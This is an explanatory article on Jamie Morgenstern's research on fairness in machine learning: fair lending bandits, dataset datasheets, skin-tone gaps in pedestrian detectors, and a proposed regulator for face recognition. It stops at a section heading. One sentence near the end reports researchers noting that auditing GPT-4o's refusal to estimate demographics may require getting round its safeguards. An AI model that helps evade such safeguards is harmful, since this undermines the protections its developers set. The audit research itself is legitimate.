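# Jamie Morgenstern's public commentary on the social effects of automated decisions

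## From market theory to fairness in machine learning, 2016 to 2018

Jamie Morgenstern is an American computer scientist who studies fairness in machine learning and how people's behaviour affects learning systems. Machine learning means fitting a model to examples, called training data, and using it to predict new cases. Banks, employers, police forces and courts now use such predictions in decisions about people. Morgenstern is an associate professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering, although a personal website still gives the earlier rank of assistant professor.

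Morgenstern began in the theory of markets. After a first degree in computer science and mathematics at the University of Chicago in 2010, Morgenstern went to Carnegie Mellon University to work with the theorist Avrim Blum, and in May 2015 defended the thesis *Market Algorithms: Incentives, Learning, and Privacy*. Morgenstern's papers from those years deal with auctions, school places and voting. Morgenstern then held a fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, took a post at Georgia Tech in spring 2018 and moved to the University of Washington in 2019. On the website, Morgenstern asks how to make machine learning robust to the behaviour of the people who generate its data, and how to keep models from worsening "inequalities already present in society". The Allen School's hiring notice of August 2019 credited Morgenstern with the term "predictive inequity" for systems that work less well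 for some demographic groups than for others.

Morgenstern has made few public statements outside research papers. Georgia Tech's index page for Morgenstern lists four items: notices of talks in 2014 and 2016, and two links to press stories from spring 2019 about a study of pedestrian detection. The other sources are a university profile, some slides, talk abstracts and a handful of policy papers. Most of the positions come from co-authored work, so readers cannot attribute a given sentence to one person.

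### How a model learns from past loans

A bank that automates lending starts with its own past records. If it trains a model to predict what loan officers decided, every past refusal counts as a correct answer, including refusals that came from prejudice, and the model learns to repeat them. Training on repayment instead of approval removes some of this bias, but the bank has repayment data only for people who got a loan.

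Suppose the bank wants an expected repayment rate of at least 75 per cent, and that 80 per cent of applicants from some neighbourhood would repay. It lends to ten of them and four default. (Four or more defaults in ten would happen by chance about one time in eight.) The bank now estimates a repayment rate of 60 per cent, so it stops lending there and never gets the repayment data that would correct its estimate. The neighbourhood loses access to credit even if no one involved is prejudiced. *Fairness in Learning* (Morgenstern, Joseph and colleagues, 2016), the slides for a talk Morgenstern gave that year, described such data feedback loops as a source of bias.

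Researchers define fair treatment in two main ways. Group fairness requires some measure of a system's performance or decisions to be similar across groups of people, for instance that a bank approve equal shares of men and women. Individual fairness, as Cynthia Dwork and colleagues framed it in 2012, requires a system to treat similar individuals similarly.

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind the slides and one that Morgenstern wrote with three others, favours individual fairness. It objects that equal approval rates can conflict with accuracy where populations really do differ. A bank could also meet such a target while mistreating individuals, say by rejecting the strongest applicants from a group it disliked and approving the weakest. Dwork's version of individual fairness is hard to apply because somebody must first decide how similar any two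 people are. Joseph and colleagues avoided this by comparing applicants only on the payoff the lender can expect from each.

### The 2016 fairness rule and its price

They use the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial named after slot machines. In each round, the learner picks one of *k* options, called arms, and sees only that arm's payoff. It tries to collect as much as possible over many rounds. In a simple lending version, each arm is a category of applicant, and each day one applicant from every category competes for a single loan. The learner's regret is how much less it collects in total than it would have by picking the best arm every time.

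Write π<sub>i</sub> for the probability that the learner picks arm *i* in a given round, and μ<sub>i</sub> for that arm's true average payoff. An algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, the following holds for every pair of arms in every round:

π<sub>i</sub> > π<sub>j</sub> only if μ<sub>i</sub> > μ<sub>j</sub>

The lender may never favour a worse candidate over a better one, or favour either of two equal candidates. Because the lender does not know the true averages, it must not prefer one candidate over another until the data show with high confidence which is better.

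Suppose δ is 5 per cent and a lender has made 100 loans to each of two categories of borrower, A and B. A's borrowers have repaid 80 of their loans and B's have repaid 60. The algorithm puts a confidence interval around each estimated repayment rate, a range that very probably contains the true rate. The formula in the paper gives a margin of about 0.27 either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1 for A and from 0.33 to 0.87 for B. Because these ranges overlap, B might still be the better risk, and the lender must toss a fair coin between the two applicants. If the observed rates stay the same, the ranges separate only after about 970 loans to each category, when the margin falls below 0.10. The lender may then prefer A. If the observed rates are also the true ones, the lender will by then have about 190 fewer repaid loans than if it had lent only to A from the start.

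The coin toss can extend to more than two categories. If the range for A overlaps the range for B, and B's overlaps C's, the lender may not favour A over B or B over C. It therefore ends up treating A and C alike, even when the whole range for A lies above the whole range for C. Joseph and colleagues call this chaining.

Chaining makes learning under the fairness rule much slower. For their lower bound, Joseph and colleagues constructed cases in which the average payoffs of neighbouring categories are equal or differ only by on the order of 1/*k*. Telling such neighbours apart takes on the order of *k*² observations of a category. The learner must meanwhile spread its picks evenly over all *k* categories, so it needs on the order of *k*³ rounds to do appreciably better than picking at random. Without the rule, it needs about *k* rounds. With ten categories, the rule therefore raises the number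 of rounds from ten to a thousand, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers every algorithm that obeys the rule, so a cleverer design will not help much.

When the lender also reads the applications, how much fairness slows learning depends on how their contents relate to repayment. If expected repayment is a weighted sum of *d* features of the application, a fair algorithm can learn in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with *d*. If repayment instead depends on a conjunction, such as having a degree, a clean driving history and no earlier default, an unconstrained learner can still learn quickly, but any fair algorithm may need a number of rounds exponential in *d*. Fair learning is fast for those classes of problem in which a learner can abstain whenever it cannot yet predict accurately, and needs to do so only a modest number of times.

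The result is surprising because the rule seems to cost a profit-seeking lender nothing. A lender with full knowledge would always choose the applicant with the highest expected payoff, which is fair by this definition. Fairness and profit conflict only while the lender is still learning. This challenges the view that discrimination is simply bad business and that a lender seeking accurate predictions will stop discriminating unprompted. In the slides, Morgenstern and colleagues write, "There's a cost to fairness", and describe it as mild in some cases and great in others.

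The rule's weak point is its notion of quality. In the slides, an applicant's "inherent 'quality'" is the revenue the lender can expect, and it entitles the applicant to the loan. If members of some group repay less often because employers and schools shut them out earlier, the rule ranks them as worse candidates and lets the lender pass over them. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this, and do not call an algorithm discriminatory merely because it gives fewer loans to a population that is less creditworthy on average. Their rule gives able applicants real but limited protection, against a lender's ignorance about their group.

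### The job talk and the 2018 profile

Morgenstern presented this work to prospective employers under the title "Towards a Theory of Fairness in Machine Learning". An abstract appears in Georgia Tech's *SCS Faculty Recruitment Series*, on a page created in October 2016, and a nearly identical one appears in MIT CSAIL's *EECS/IDSS Special Seminar*. The abstract begins with companies that use records of what people click and search for to set air fares and to choose advertisements and news stories. Morgenstern drew two concerns from this. The first was that people who know their behaviour affects future prices have a reason to change it, so an algorithm should withstand manipulation. The second was whether algorithms that affect everyday life respect privacy and treat people fairly. The first concern comes directly from auction theory, and the talk closed with Morgenstern's work on auctions.

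The abstract introduces the bandit rule as a version of "fair equality of opportunity". The phrase is best known from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for the more demanding principle that people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The bandit rule compares people as they are when they apply.

By 2018 the emphasis had moved to fairness. That September, Georgia Tech published *Jamie Morgenstern Wants to Bring Fairness to Machine Learning*, for which university writer Tess Malone interviewed the new assistant professor. Malone paraphrases Morgenstern as saying that the whole machine learning pipeline needs scrutiny, from gathering and cleaning data to training and using the model. She also paraphrases an example in which a model learns one population's historical advantage in getting mortgages and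 reproduces it.

Morgenstern worried about "over-tailoring the information you're finding from this limited data". Statisticians call this overfitting. It happens when a model fits accidents of a small sample as if they were general facts, much as the bank did with its ten borrowers. Morgenstern also contrasted economists, who tend to assume rational people and full knowledge of the data's distribution, with computer scientists, who plan for the worst case, and said that "neither is perfect".

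Morgenstern's most direct remark about values in the profile is that "we should make our systems more equitable and not profitable". Taken literally, it sets equity against profit and fits badly with a 2016 rule that measures a person's claim to a loan by the lender's revenue. Morgenstern may have meant "not merely profitable", but one spoken sentence in a campus profile is too little evidence to tell. The research was also broadening. In 2018 Morgenstern and co-authors published *The Price of Fair PCA*, on a common method for compressing data into fewer numbers, which can introduce new bias. The Allen School described the wider aim of such work as models that treat demographic groups "with similarly high fidelity", a form of group fairness.

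### Datasheets for datasets

Concern for the whole pipeline had already led to *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every dataset come with a document recording why and how its makers produced it, what it contains and what people should use it for. Timnit Gebru, Morgenstern and Briana Vecchione did much of the work while at Microsoft. The seven authors posted a first draft on 23 March 2018, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, published the paper in 2021.

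The model is the electronics industry, where even a cheap capacitor comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because a small flaw that hardly matters in one circuit can ruin another. An engineer can use the datasheet to check whether the part suits the job. Someone who downloaded a dataset in 2018 usually had nothing comparable, even though a skew in the data could affect a whole system, much as a faulty capacitor can.

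The questions fall into seven groups, which follow the life of a dataset. One question from each, in shortened form, gives the flavour:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who funded the dataset, and for what purpose? |
| Composition | Is it a sample of some larger set, and does it represent that set? |
| Collection process | Did the people in the data consent to its collection and use? |
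| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
| Distribution | Under what licence or terms will others receive it? |
| Maintenance | Who will correct errors, and how will users hear of it? |

The relevant question for the bank's loan files is the one about composition. An accurate answer would be that the files record repayment only for approved applicants, and a developer who read it would know not to treat the data as representative of all applicants.

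Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large technology companies. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the authors distributed them among the other stages. They also reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no. They wanted makers to read the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans, and opposed automating the answers for the same reason.

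A datasheet can prevent an honest mistake, such as unknowingly using a dataset for a purpose its makers had warned against, but it does not stop a user who ignores the warning or verify what the makers wrote. "Datasheets for Datasets" also acknowledges that makers cannot foresee every use, and that finding a bias often requires demographic labels that they do not have and perhaps should not collect. With data copied from websites, there may be no way to ask anyone for consent, a problem Morgenstern met again in a later audit of scraped data. Datasheets also take time to write and may expose a company to legal risk.

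*Datasheets for Datasets* has more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), and by 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets internally. Actual use appears more limited. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) found that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had steadily tightened its documentation rules for dataset papers, while ICML and ICLR, its closest peers, required no datasheet. They knew of no major computer vision conference that enforced or actively promoted datasheets, although much of the concern about biased data began with images of faces. They also say that people who use datasets seldom consult datasheets, but theirs is a position paper and they did not measure this.

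Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, measured how completely popular datasets are documented. They checked the download pages of 100 datasets from four public repositories against a list of items drawn largely from the datasheet questions. Very few pages covered more than half the items. Two of the 100 named uses to avoid, and none analysed the possible effects on the people in the data. Only two of the 38 datasets about people had any information on consent. The study first appeared in 2023, so the pages it describes are older than its 2025 posting suggests.

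More recent figures are better, at least for research papers. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) checked 602 papers that introduce datasets against the 30 fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The average paper covered 64 per cent of the fields. Over 90 per cent discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of data collection. A language model labelled 500 of the papers with no human check, so the averages are approximate. The difference from the earlier study is probably partly due to where each team looked, since authors write papers for reviewers and many people who download a dataset never open the paper.

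Pressure to document datasets and models is growing. In 2026, NeurIPS required dataset submissions to include Croissant's responsible-AI fields. In July of that year, the US standards agency NIST published a draft by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, with templates for datasets and models. NIST hopes the templates will become an international standard, though adoption would be voluntary.

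Compulsory forms create demand for software that fills them in. Arda and colleagues built a tool that drafts the metadata from a paper for people to inspect and correct. It was least reliable on the long descriptive answers about responsible use, which were the ones Gebru, Morgenstern and their co-authors most wanted a person to stop and think about.

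## The 2019 study of pedestrian detection and skin tone

Early in 2019 Morgenstern, still at Georgia Tech, turned from lending to pedestrian detection. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) asked whether software that finds pedestrians in camera images works equally well on people with lighter and darker skin. This software is a type of object detector, a program that finds things in an image and draws a box around each. Benjamin Wilson was then a PhD student at Georgia Tech and Judy Hoffman an assistant professor. The three researchers compared average performance across the two groups, so their study concerns group fairness, unlike the 2016 lending rule.

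### Labelling the pedestrians

The images came from BDD100K, a large public collection of driving scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The collection marks people with boxes but does not record their skin tone. Wilson and colleagues added skin tone labels using the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin into six types by its reaction to sunlight. They grouped types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker.

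The researchers first tried to label people of every size, but even the same annotator labelled the same picture differently on different occasions. They blamed the tiny images, and then kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. BDD100K's training images contained 4,979 such people, each labelled by three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. At least two workers agreed on a skin tone for 3,513 people, of whom 2,724 were lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned. The researchers labelled the validation images, used for testing, themselves. These contained 387 lighter-skinned people and 100 darker-skinned people.

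The size limit made the labels more reliable, but it restricts the results to people fairly close to the camera and excludes distant pedestrians, whom a car has the most time to avoid.

The main test covered eight detectors, four versions each of two leading designs, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. All eight were trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs with labelled objects, and not on BDD100K.

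### Loose fits and tight fits

A detector rarely draws exactly the box a human annotator drew, so a test needs a rule for what counts as a match. The usual measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far left. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000 in total, so the overlap is 0.67. That passes a loose threshold of 0.5 but fails a tight one of 0.75. The overall score averages the results for ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

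Wilson and colleagues calculated average precision at each threshold, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The overall score, averaged over the eight detectors, was 59.2 for lighter-skinned people and 54.6 for darker-skinned people. The scores were 67.1 and 55.9 with a tight fit, and 92.0 and 91.4 with a loose fit, at which two detectors did better on darker-skinned people.

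In this test, the detectors found darker-skinned people about as well as lighter-skinned people but placed the boxes around them less accurately. A badly placed box could still matter in a car, for instance if the software uses it to judge how far away someone is, but the study did not examine this. Part of the tight-fit gap may come from differences in how annotators drew the boxes. BDD100K's boxes around people often include an umbrella or a suitcase, while MS COCO's generally do not, so a detector trained on MS COCO can score lower even when its box is reasonable. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the Faster R-CNN versions on BDD100K instead, its tight-fit gap fell from 9.5 points to 6.3.

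The paper also defines "predictive inequity" with a formula:

E[max(ℓ(f(x)) − ℓ(f(x′)), 0)]

Here x is a random lighter-skinned person, x′ is a random darker-skinned person, and ℓ is the error that the detector f makes on each. The formula does not fit its purpose because, as printed, it counts only pairs in which the lighter-skinned person gets the larger error, and it can be above zero for a detector that treats both groups alike. For example, if a detector misses a random half of each group and a miss counts as an error of 1, the formula gives 0.25. The paper's results do not depend on the formula, since the experiments compare average precision.

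Press reports presented the overall gap as a difference in pedestrians' chances of being detected, and then of being hit. Georgia Tech's *Research Reveals Possibly Fatal Consequences of Algorithmic Bias* described the models as "nearly 5 percent less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians". The Independent reported that the technology makes cars more likely to drive into black people, and Axios' *How human bias seeps into autonomous vehicles' AI* reported that black people are "more likely to get hit". Vox, which many of the others followed, used the headline *Self-driving Cars May Be Likelier to Hit Black People than White People* (2019). The loose-fit scores do not support the claim about detection, and the study measured no collisions. Fitzpatrick types 4 to 6 also include many people who are not Black. Wilson and colleagues are partly to blame, because they wrote of "uniformly poorer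 performance" on the darker group.

### How certain was the gap?

With only 100 darker-skinned people in the test, chance could have had a large effect. Wilson and colleagues give a margin of error for this. With probability 1 − δ, the true score lies within

√(ln(k/δ) / n)

of the measured one, where n is the number of people in the group and k the number of detectors. For one detector, 100 people and a δ of 5 per cent, the margin is √(3.0/100), or about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 387 lighter-skinned people it is a little under 0.09. Even the tight-fit gap of 0.112 is well within these margins.

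Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern calculated that confirming a true detection gap of 5 percentage points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians. The margins of error for the two groups would then be about 1.6 and 2.7 points, which together are smaller than the gap. They knew of no academic driving dataset with that many pedestrians who appear large in the image.

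The formula is conservative because it has to hold for any pattern of errors. A rougher calculation, treating each score as a simple percentage, gives the tight-fit gap a standard error of about 5.5 points. By that estimate, the 11.2-point gap is borderline evidence of a real difference, and the overall gap of 4.6 points is very weak evidence. The agreement among eight detectors adds less evidence than it seems to, because all eight were trained on the same photographs and tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people.

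The eight detectors had not been trained on BDD100K, so its training images could be used for a larger test, with nearly eight times as many darker-skinned people. The paper's appendix has the results. The table shows the lighter group's average score minus the darker group's, in points, so a negative number means the detectors did better on darker-skinned people.

| People tested | Overall | Loose fit | Tight fit |
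|---|---|---|---|
| Validation images, everyone | 4.6 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| Validation images, without partly hidden people | 4.8 | 0.1 | 12.5 |
| Training images, everyone | −1.4 | −2.5 | −0.2 |
| Training images, without partly hidden people | 1.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

In the main text, Wilson and colleagues write that the pattern persists in the training images, and cite this as a reason for confidence. In the appendix, however, they report that the gap there "did not seem to persist", and suggest either sampling error or some large difference between the two parts of BDD100K. A tight-fit gap reappeared only after they removed people partly hidden by others or by objects, and it was less than a third the size of the original. This is the most important weakness in the study, and Georgia Tech's article leaves it out.

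### Occlusion, time of day and reweighting

Occlusion does not explain the gap in the validation images. Darker-skinned people might have appeared more often in crowds, where other bodies hide part of them, but removing partly hidden people raised both groups' scores and slightly widened the tight-fit gap.

Morgenstern and her colleagues also found no evidence that time of day explained the gap. They tested the Faster R-CNN model they had trained on BDD100K. By day, it scored 57.2 on lighter-skinned people and 54.6 on darker-skinned people. At night, it scored 43.3 and 50.8, respectively, but the night images included only 15 darker-skinned people. The paper's own formula gives a margin of error of about 45 points for a group that small.

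The third possible cause was the way detectors are trained. Training adjusts a detector to minimize its loss function, a measure of error that usually counts every example equally. BDD100K's training images contain about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned ones, so the lighter-skinned group can have up to 3.5 times as much influence on what the detector learns. Wilson and colleagues reweighted the loss function by multiplying errors on darker-skinned people by 2, 3, 5 or 10, and trained the detector ten times at each setting.

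With a weight of 3, the overall score rose for both groups, from 51.8 to 53.9 for darker-skinned people and from 54.6 to 55.8 for lighter-skinned people, which cut the gap from 2.8 points to 1.9. The tight-fit gap fell from 6.3 to 5.1, and no other weight brought it lower. The paper calls this a partial mitigation. Georgia Tech wrote that the team "was able to correct for the inequity", which overstates the result.

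According to the same article, the 3.5-to-1 imbalance made results better for lighter-skinned people. The imbalance cannot explain the widely reported 5 per cent figure, because the eight detectors behind that figure were not trained on BDD100K. MS COCO may have a similar imbalance, but the study did not label the people in it.

People often use "too little data" to describe two different problems. A model has less information about a small group, which only more examples can fix. The group also gets less emphasis in training, which developers can change by reweighting the existing images.

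### What Morgenstern told the press

The main lesson, Morgenstern told Vox, was that vision systems with structures like those in the study "should be looked at more closely". The Washington Times (2019) and The Week's *Self-driving cars 'less likely to spot black pedestrians'* both quoted this comment. The claim is modest, and the evidence supports it.

Morgenstern was more critical in remarks to Georgia Tech, saying, "Companies don't want the public to know about any issues of inaccuracy," and advising consumers to ask a lot of questions. The study has no evidence about companies' motives, although the companies were secretive. Questions from car buyers also offer little protection to pedestrians, who did not choose the car. A year later Morgenstern and co-authors proposed a federal office to oversee face recognition.

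Morgenstern also complained that "developers blame any biased outcomes of their system on biased historical trends" or on biased training data. Morgenstern's example, as in the 2018 profile, was lending, where a developer can point out that whiter neighbourhoods applied for more loans and got more. Morgenstern said that "no one deserves to be hit by a car" and thought this excuse would fail for self-driving cars, because no group's past behaviour could justify putting its members at greater risk.

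This argument is about what could justify a disparity, whatever caused it. The 2016 rule ranked applicants by expected repayment, but pedestrians have no counterpart to creditworthiness that would make it fair for a detector to work less well for some of them. The reweighting test suggests that part of the disparity may come from the developer's choice of loss function, so a developer may not be able to blame the disparity entirely on unbalanced training data.

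### Objections

The Washington Times reported that Vox had advised readers to take the study "with a grain of salt" because it had not been peer reviewed and had not tested any system in use on the road. The Week also reported Vox's explanation that the researchers had to use public substitutes because companies do not open their data to scrutiny.

The harshest criticism appeared in The Drive, in Courtney Ehrlichman's article *Racist Self-Driving Cars Concerns Are (Well-Intentioned) Clickbait*. Ehrlichman, a transport consultant, disclosed that she had a client in the field. Martial Hebert, director of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, told her that self-driving sensors don't use facial recognition, since a pedestrian's face takes up only a few pixels. Her client, the chief executive of Allvision, said skin colour is irrelevant because nobody walks around naked.

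Neither remark counters the finding. Wilson and colleagues tested how well detectors find whole people, not faces. A detector can do worse on a group without identifying its members, for example if they stand out less from the background. Ehrlichman also quoted the paper on how hard it was to label skin tone, but that passage is about the small images that the researchers then excluded.

Her point about other sensors was stronger. Most developers combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and radar, which uses radio waves. Neither lidar nor radar detects colour, so a car with all three has a safeguard that a test on photographs doesn't cover. Ehrlichman conceded that the study might be one more reason not to build a car that relies on cameras alone.

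Kate Crawford, an AI researcher who was not involved in the study, defended it on Twitter. The Independent quoted her reply to critics who made the point about production systems. She said that ideally academics would test the manufacturers' own models and training data, but that these are "never made available (a problem in itself)", and that studies like this one "offer strong insights into very real risks". The first half of the reply is fair, and puts the burden on the companies that hold the evidence. But secrecy does not make public detectors a good guide to private ones. The study also did not support Crawford's earlier tweet that pedestrian deaths from self-driving cars are "not evenly distributed", because it did not count deaths. The coverage included one observation from an actual vehicle, a troubling anecdote recalled by Axios. Samantha Huang, an investor at BMW's venture fund,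 had ridden in a test car that failed to detect two black pedestrians.

### Later tests

Four years later a larger study appeared to confirm the gap. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that eight detectors were about 7.5 per cent more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones, and almost 20 per cent more accurate for adults than for children. Jie Zhang, a computer scientist at King's, said that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" that their cars have the same biases.

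The skin-tone figure did not last. The study behind the announcement, *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), measured each detector's miss rate (the share of people it fails to find) and counted a detection even if it matched the person's position only loosely. In one draft, the detectors missed an average of 38.6 per cent of darker-skinned people and 31.1 per cent of lighter-skinned people. Nearly all of the difference came from YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of about 31 and 28 percentage points. The other six detectors had an average gap of about 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78 per cent, which looks more like a processing error than a property of two different detectors.

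After revision, the average gap was 0.44 points, far too small to distinguish from chance with 789 darker-skinned people in the data. In dry weather, YOLOX and RetinaNet now missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. The team presented the journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), at a software engineering conference in June 2025. Its abstract reports that detectors miss children more often than adults, by about 20 points, and show gender bias at night, but it reports no skin-tone gap.

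Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from the 2019 study, and their counts of 2,724 and 789 match its training images exactly, so their sample was not independent. Their final result therefore agrees with the 2019 appendix that, on these people and with a loose fit, detectors miss the two groups about equally often. It does not test the claim about tight fits.

*FACET* (2023), a benchmark for fairness in computer vision that sorts people into ten skin tones, gives some independent support for that claim. It is not a driving test, and the figures here come from a single detector. With a tight fit, the detector found 93.3 per cent of people with the lightest skin and 90.1 per cent of those with the darkest. With a loose fit, it found 99.0 and 98.2 per cent. The pattern resembles that of 2019, but the tight-fit gap is much smaller. The loose-fit gap is small too, but the detector still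 missed 1.8 per cent of the darkest-skinned people against 1.0 per cent of the lightest-skinned, and for safety the ratio of misses may matter more than the difference in percentage points.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) still cites a skin-tone gap as settled in its introduction, and later mentions 2.8 per cent lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The 2019 study reported the same figure for the detector trained on BDD100K, but as the overall gap across all hours. At night, that detector's precision was higher for darker-skinned people. The 2025 team's own experiments concern posture. Across 194,909 pedestrians, eight detectors tended to do worse on people with parallel legs or straight elbows, and on people seen from the side, as someone crossing the road usually is. Two samples of 100 people could easily differ in these respects.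 The dataset is far larger than the 16,000 people that the 2019 calculation called for, but the team labelled it for pose and not for skin tone.

After detecting a pedestrian, a car must also decide whether to stop. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models that some researchers want to use for such decisions in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026). They showed four models street images with a single pedestrian. When a model judged that the person meant to cross and that the car had to stop, they asked it whether the car should stop and, separately, what the person's skin tone was. Qwen-2.5-VL chose to stop for 7 per cent of the people it labelled "fair white" and for none of those it labelled "dark".

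A model that stops for 7 per cent of the people it should stop for is unfit to drive anyone. The models were small enough to run inside a car, and the skin-tone labels were the models' own estimates. The direction of the bias also varied. Another model, SPHINX, stopped for 20 per cent of the people it labelled Black and 10 per cent of those it labelled White. GPT-4o's safeguards prevented it from estimating anyone's demographic traits, so Yoldas and colleagues had to exclude it from the image test. They note that an audit may require getting round such safeguards.

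The researchers expected bias because American drivers yield less often to Black pedestrians, who wait about 32 per cent longer to cross. If driving software learns from records of human behaviour, its developers could again blame history, an excuse that Morgenstern thought self-driving cars had ruled out. That explanation might be correct, but it would give them no better reason to leave the bias in place.

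## Face recognition and scraped training data, 2020 to 2026

In 2019 Morgenstern advised consumers to question companies about their systems. In the May 2020 white paper *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, Morgenstern and three co-authors proposed a federal office that could demand answers from companies that make facial recognition technology and keep their products off the market (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020). They use the term for software that finds a face in an image, identifies the person or estimates traits such as age and sex.

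Erik Learned-Miller had helped create Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used collection of face photographs. Joy Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group. In 2018, she and Timnit Gebru had shown that commercial software misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women more often than that of other people. A MacArthur Foundation grant to the League paid for the white paper.

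The four thought the usual remedies were too weak on their own. Companies can ignore ethical principles, and local laws cover few uses and often expire within five years. Test results hold only for conditions like those of the test, so a system that scores well on mugshots may do poorly on police body camera footage.

### The drug regulator as a model

Learned-Miller and colleagues model their proposal for face recognition on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and medical devices may go on sale. The FDA can approve a drug that isn't safe for everyone, for stated uses and with warnings about who should not take it. The proposal would treat face recognition the same way, because no system works on every face in every light.

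A manufacturer would begin by specifying the product's intended use: whom the system should recognise, who may operate it, where and in what conditions, how good the images must be, which decisions it may support and which uses are prohibited. The system should also detect when an image is too poor and decline to answer instead of guessing.

The office would group products with similar uses and place each group in a risk class:

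| Risk | Examples | Likely requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Sorting personal photos | Generic public tests may be enough |
| Medium | Renewing a driving licence, unlocking a phone | Statistics on errors and harms, and sometimes local certification |
| High | Matching a suspect against a felony database, judging job applicants | The same statistics, evidence from real conditions of use, and approval of each installation |

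High-risk products would need two approvals. The first would resemble the FDA's decision to allow a drug on the market, and the second a doctor's decision to prescribe it to a particular patient. For example, a system approved for shops in general might still be wrong for one of them.

The burden of proof would fall on the manufacturer, which would submit test results and estimate the risks of normal use, the likelihood of misuse and the harm misuse could do. A panel of experts, independent of the industry but partly funded by its fees, would then approve or reject the product. After that, makers and users of medium- and high-risk systems would have to record known errors and harms, and a persistent fault could lead to a recall.

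### Police identification under the scheme

The white paper classes software as high risk if it compares a suspect's photograph with a database of convicted felons. A company selling such software might specify that it works on sharp, front-facing photographs of adults, that only trained detectives may use it, and that a match is a lead to follow up and never sufficient grounds for arrest. The company would then have to show that the software is reliable on the photographs detectives actually have.

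Error rates differ enormously between products. The white paper cites tests by NIST in which software searched pictures of 12 million people for the person in a good-quality portrait. The best algorithms put the wrong person first in about one in a thousand searches, and others did so almost half the time.

Errors also depend on who is in the database. In one of NIST's examples, software wrongly matched pairs of Polish people in 46 of every million comparisons, and pairs of Vietnamese people in 2,400. At those rates, comparing a suspect with 100,000 people of the same nationality would produce about 5 false matches for a Polish suspect and 240 for a Vietnamese one. National approval could therefore hide a serious local problem, which is the best argument for the second approval. Learned-Miller and colleagues suggest going further for face recognition on body cameras, with approval by the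 affected communities in each region and certification of every officer.

The medical analogy is weakest at this point. A doctor prescribes a drug for the patient's benefit, and the patient usually knows about it and can report side effects, whereas a person the police search for may have interests opposed to the officer's and may never hear of the search. The white paper acknowledges that secret use prevents people from contesting a decision, but its reporting rule covers only known errors, and often only the police could know about them.

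### Bans, burdens and federal law

Opponents of face recognition can object that a licence would make the technology look acceptable. The body-camera example supports this objection, since the white paper discusses how to license a use that California had barred to police for three years. The white paper also states that constant live surveillance "violates any reasonable guarantee of privacy", and better accuracy would not change that.

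The authors allow outright bans "where deemed appropriate", and the Algorithmic Justice League's *Facial Recognition Technologies In The Wild*, a web page summarising the proposal, mentions "redlines". But the scheme has no prohibited class, and none of its six numbered recommendations is to ban a specific use. The objection is strong when applied to live surveillance but weak when applied to unlocking a phone.

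The technology industry complains that regulation slows growth and innovation. Learned-Miller and colleagues reply that a photo-sorting app would face little scrutiny, and that a product resembling an approved one could build on the earlier analysis. They add that some companies would welcome rules that also bind their competitors. They do not estimate the cost. Fees and field trials would burden small firms most, although a firm whose software can help send someone to prison should expect to pay for testing it.

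In 2020 federal law addressed only a few uses of face recognition. Bills introduced in 2019 would have required consent for some commercial uses, kept the technology out of federally supported housing and required warrants for some kinds of tracking, but all lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2021. Washington had become the first state to regulate police use in detail, and several cities had suspended government use. The white paper's legal survey needs checking before anyone relies on it, because it attributes the ban on age discrimination at work to an "Equal Pay Act of 1932". The relevant law is the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967.

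### Does collecting more faces of a group help it?

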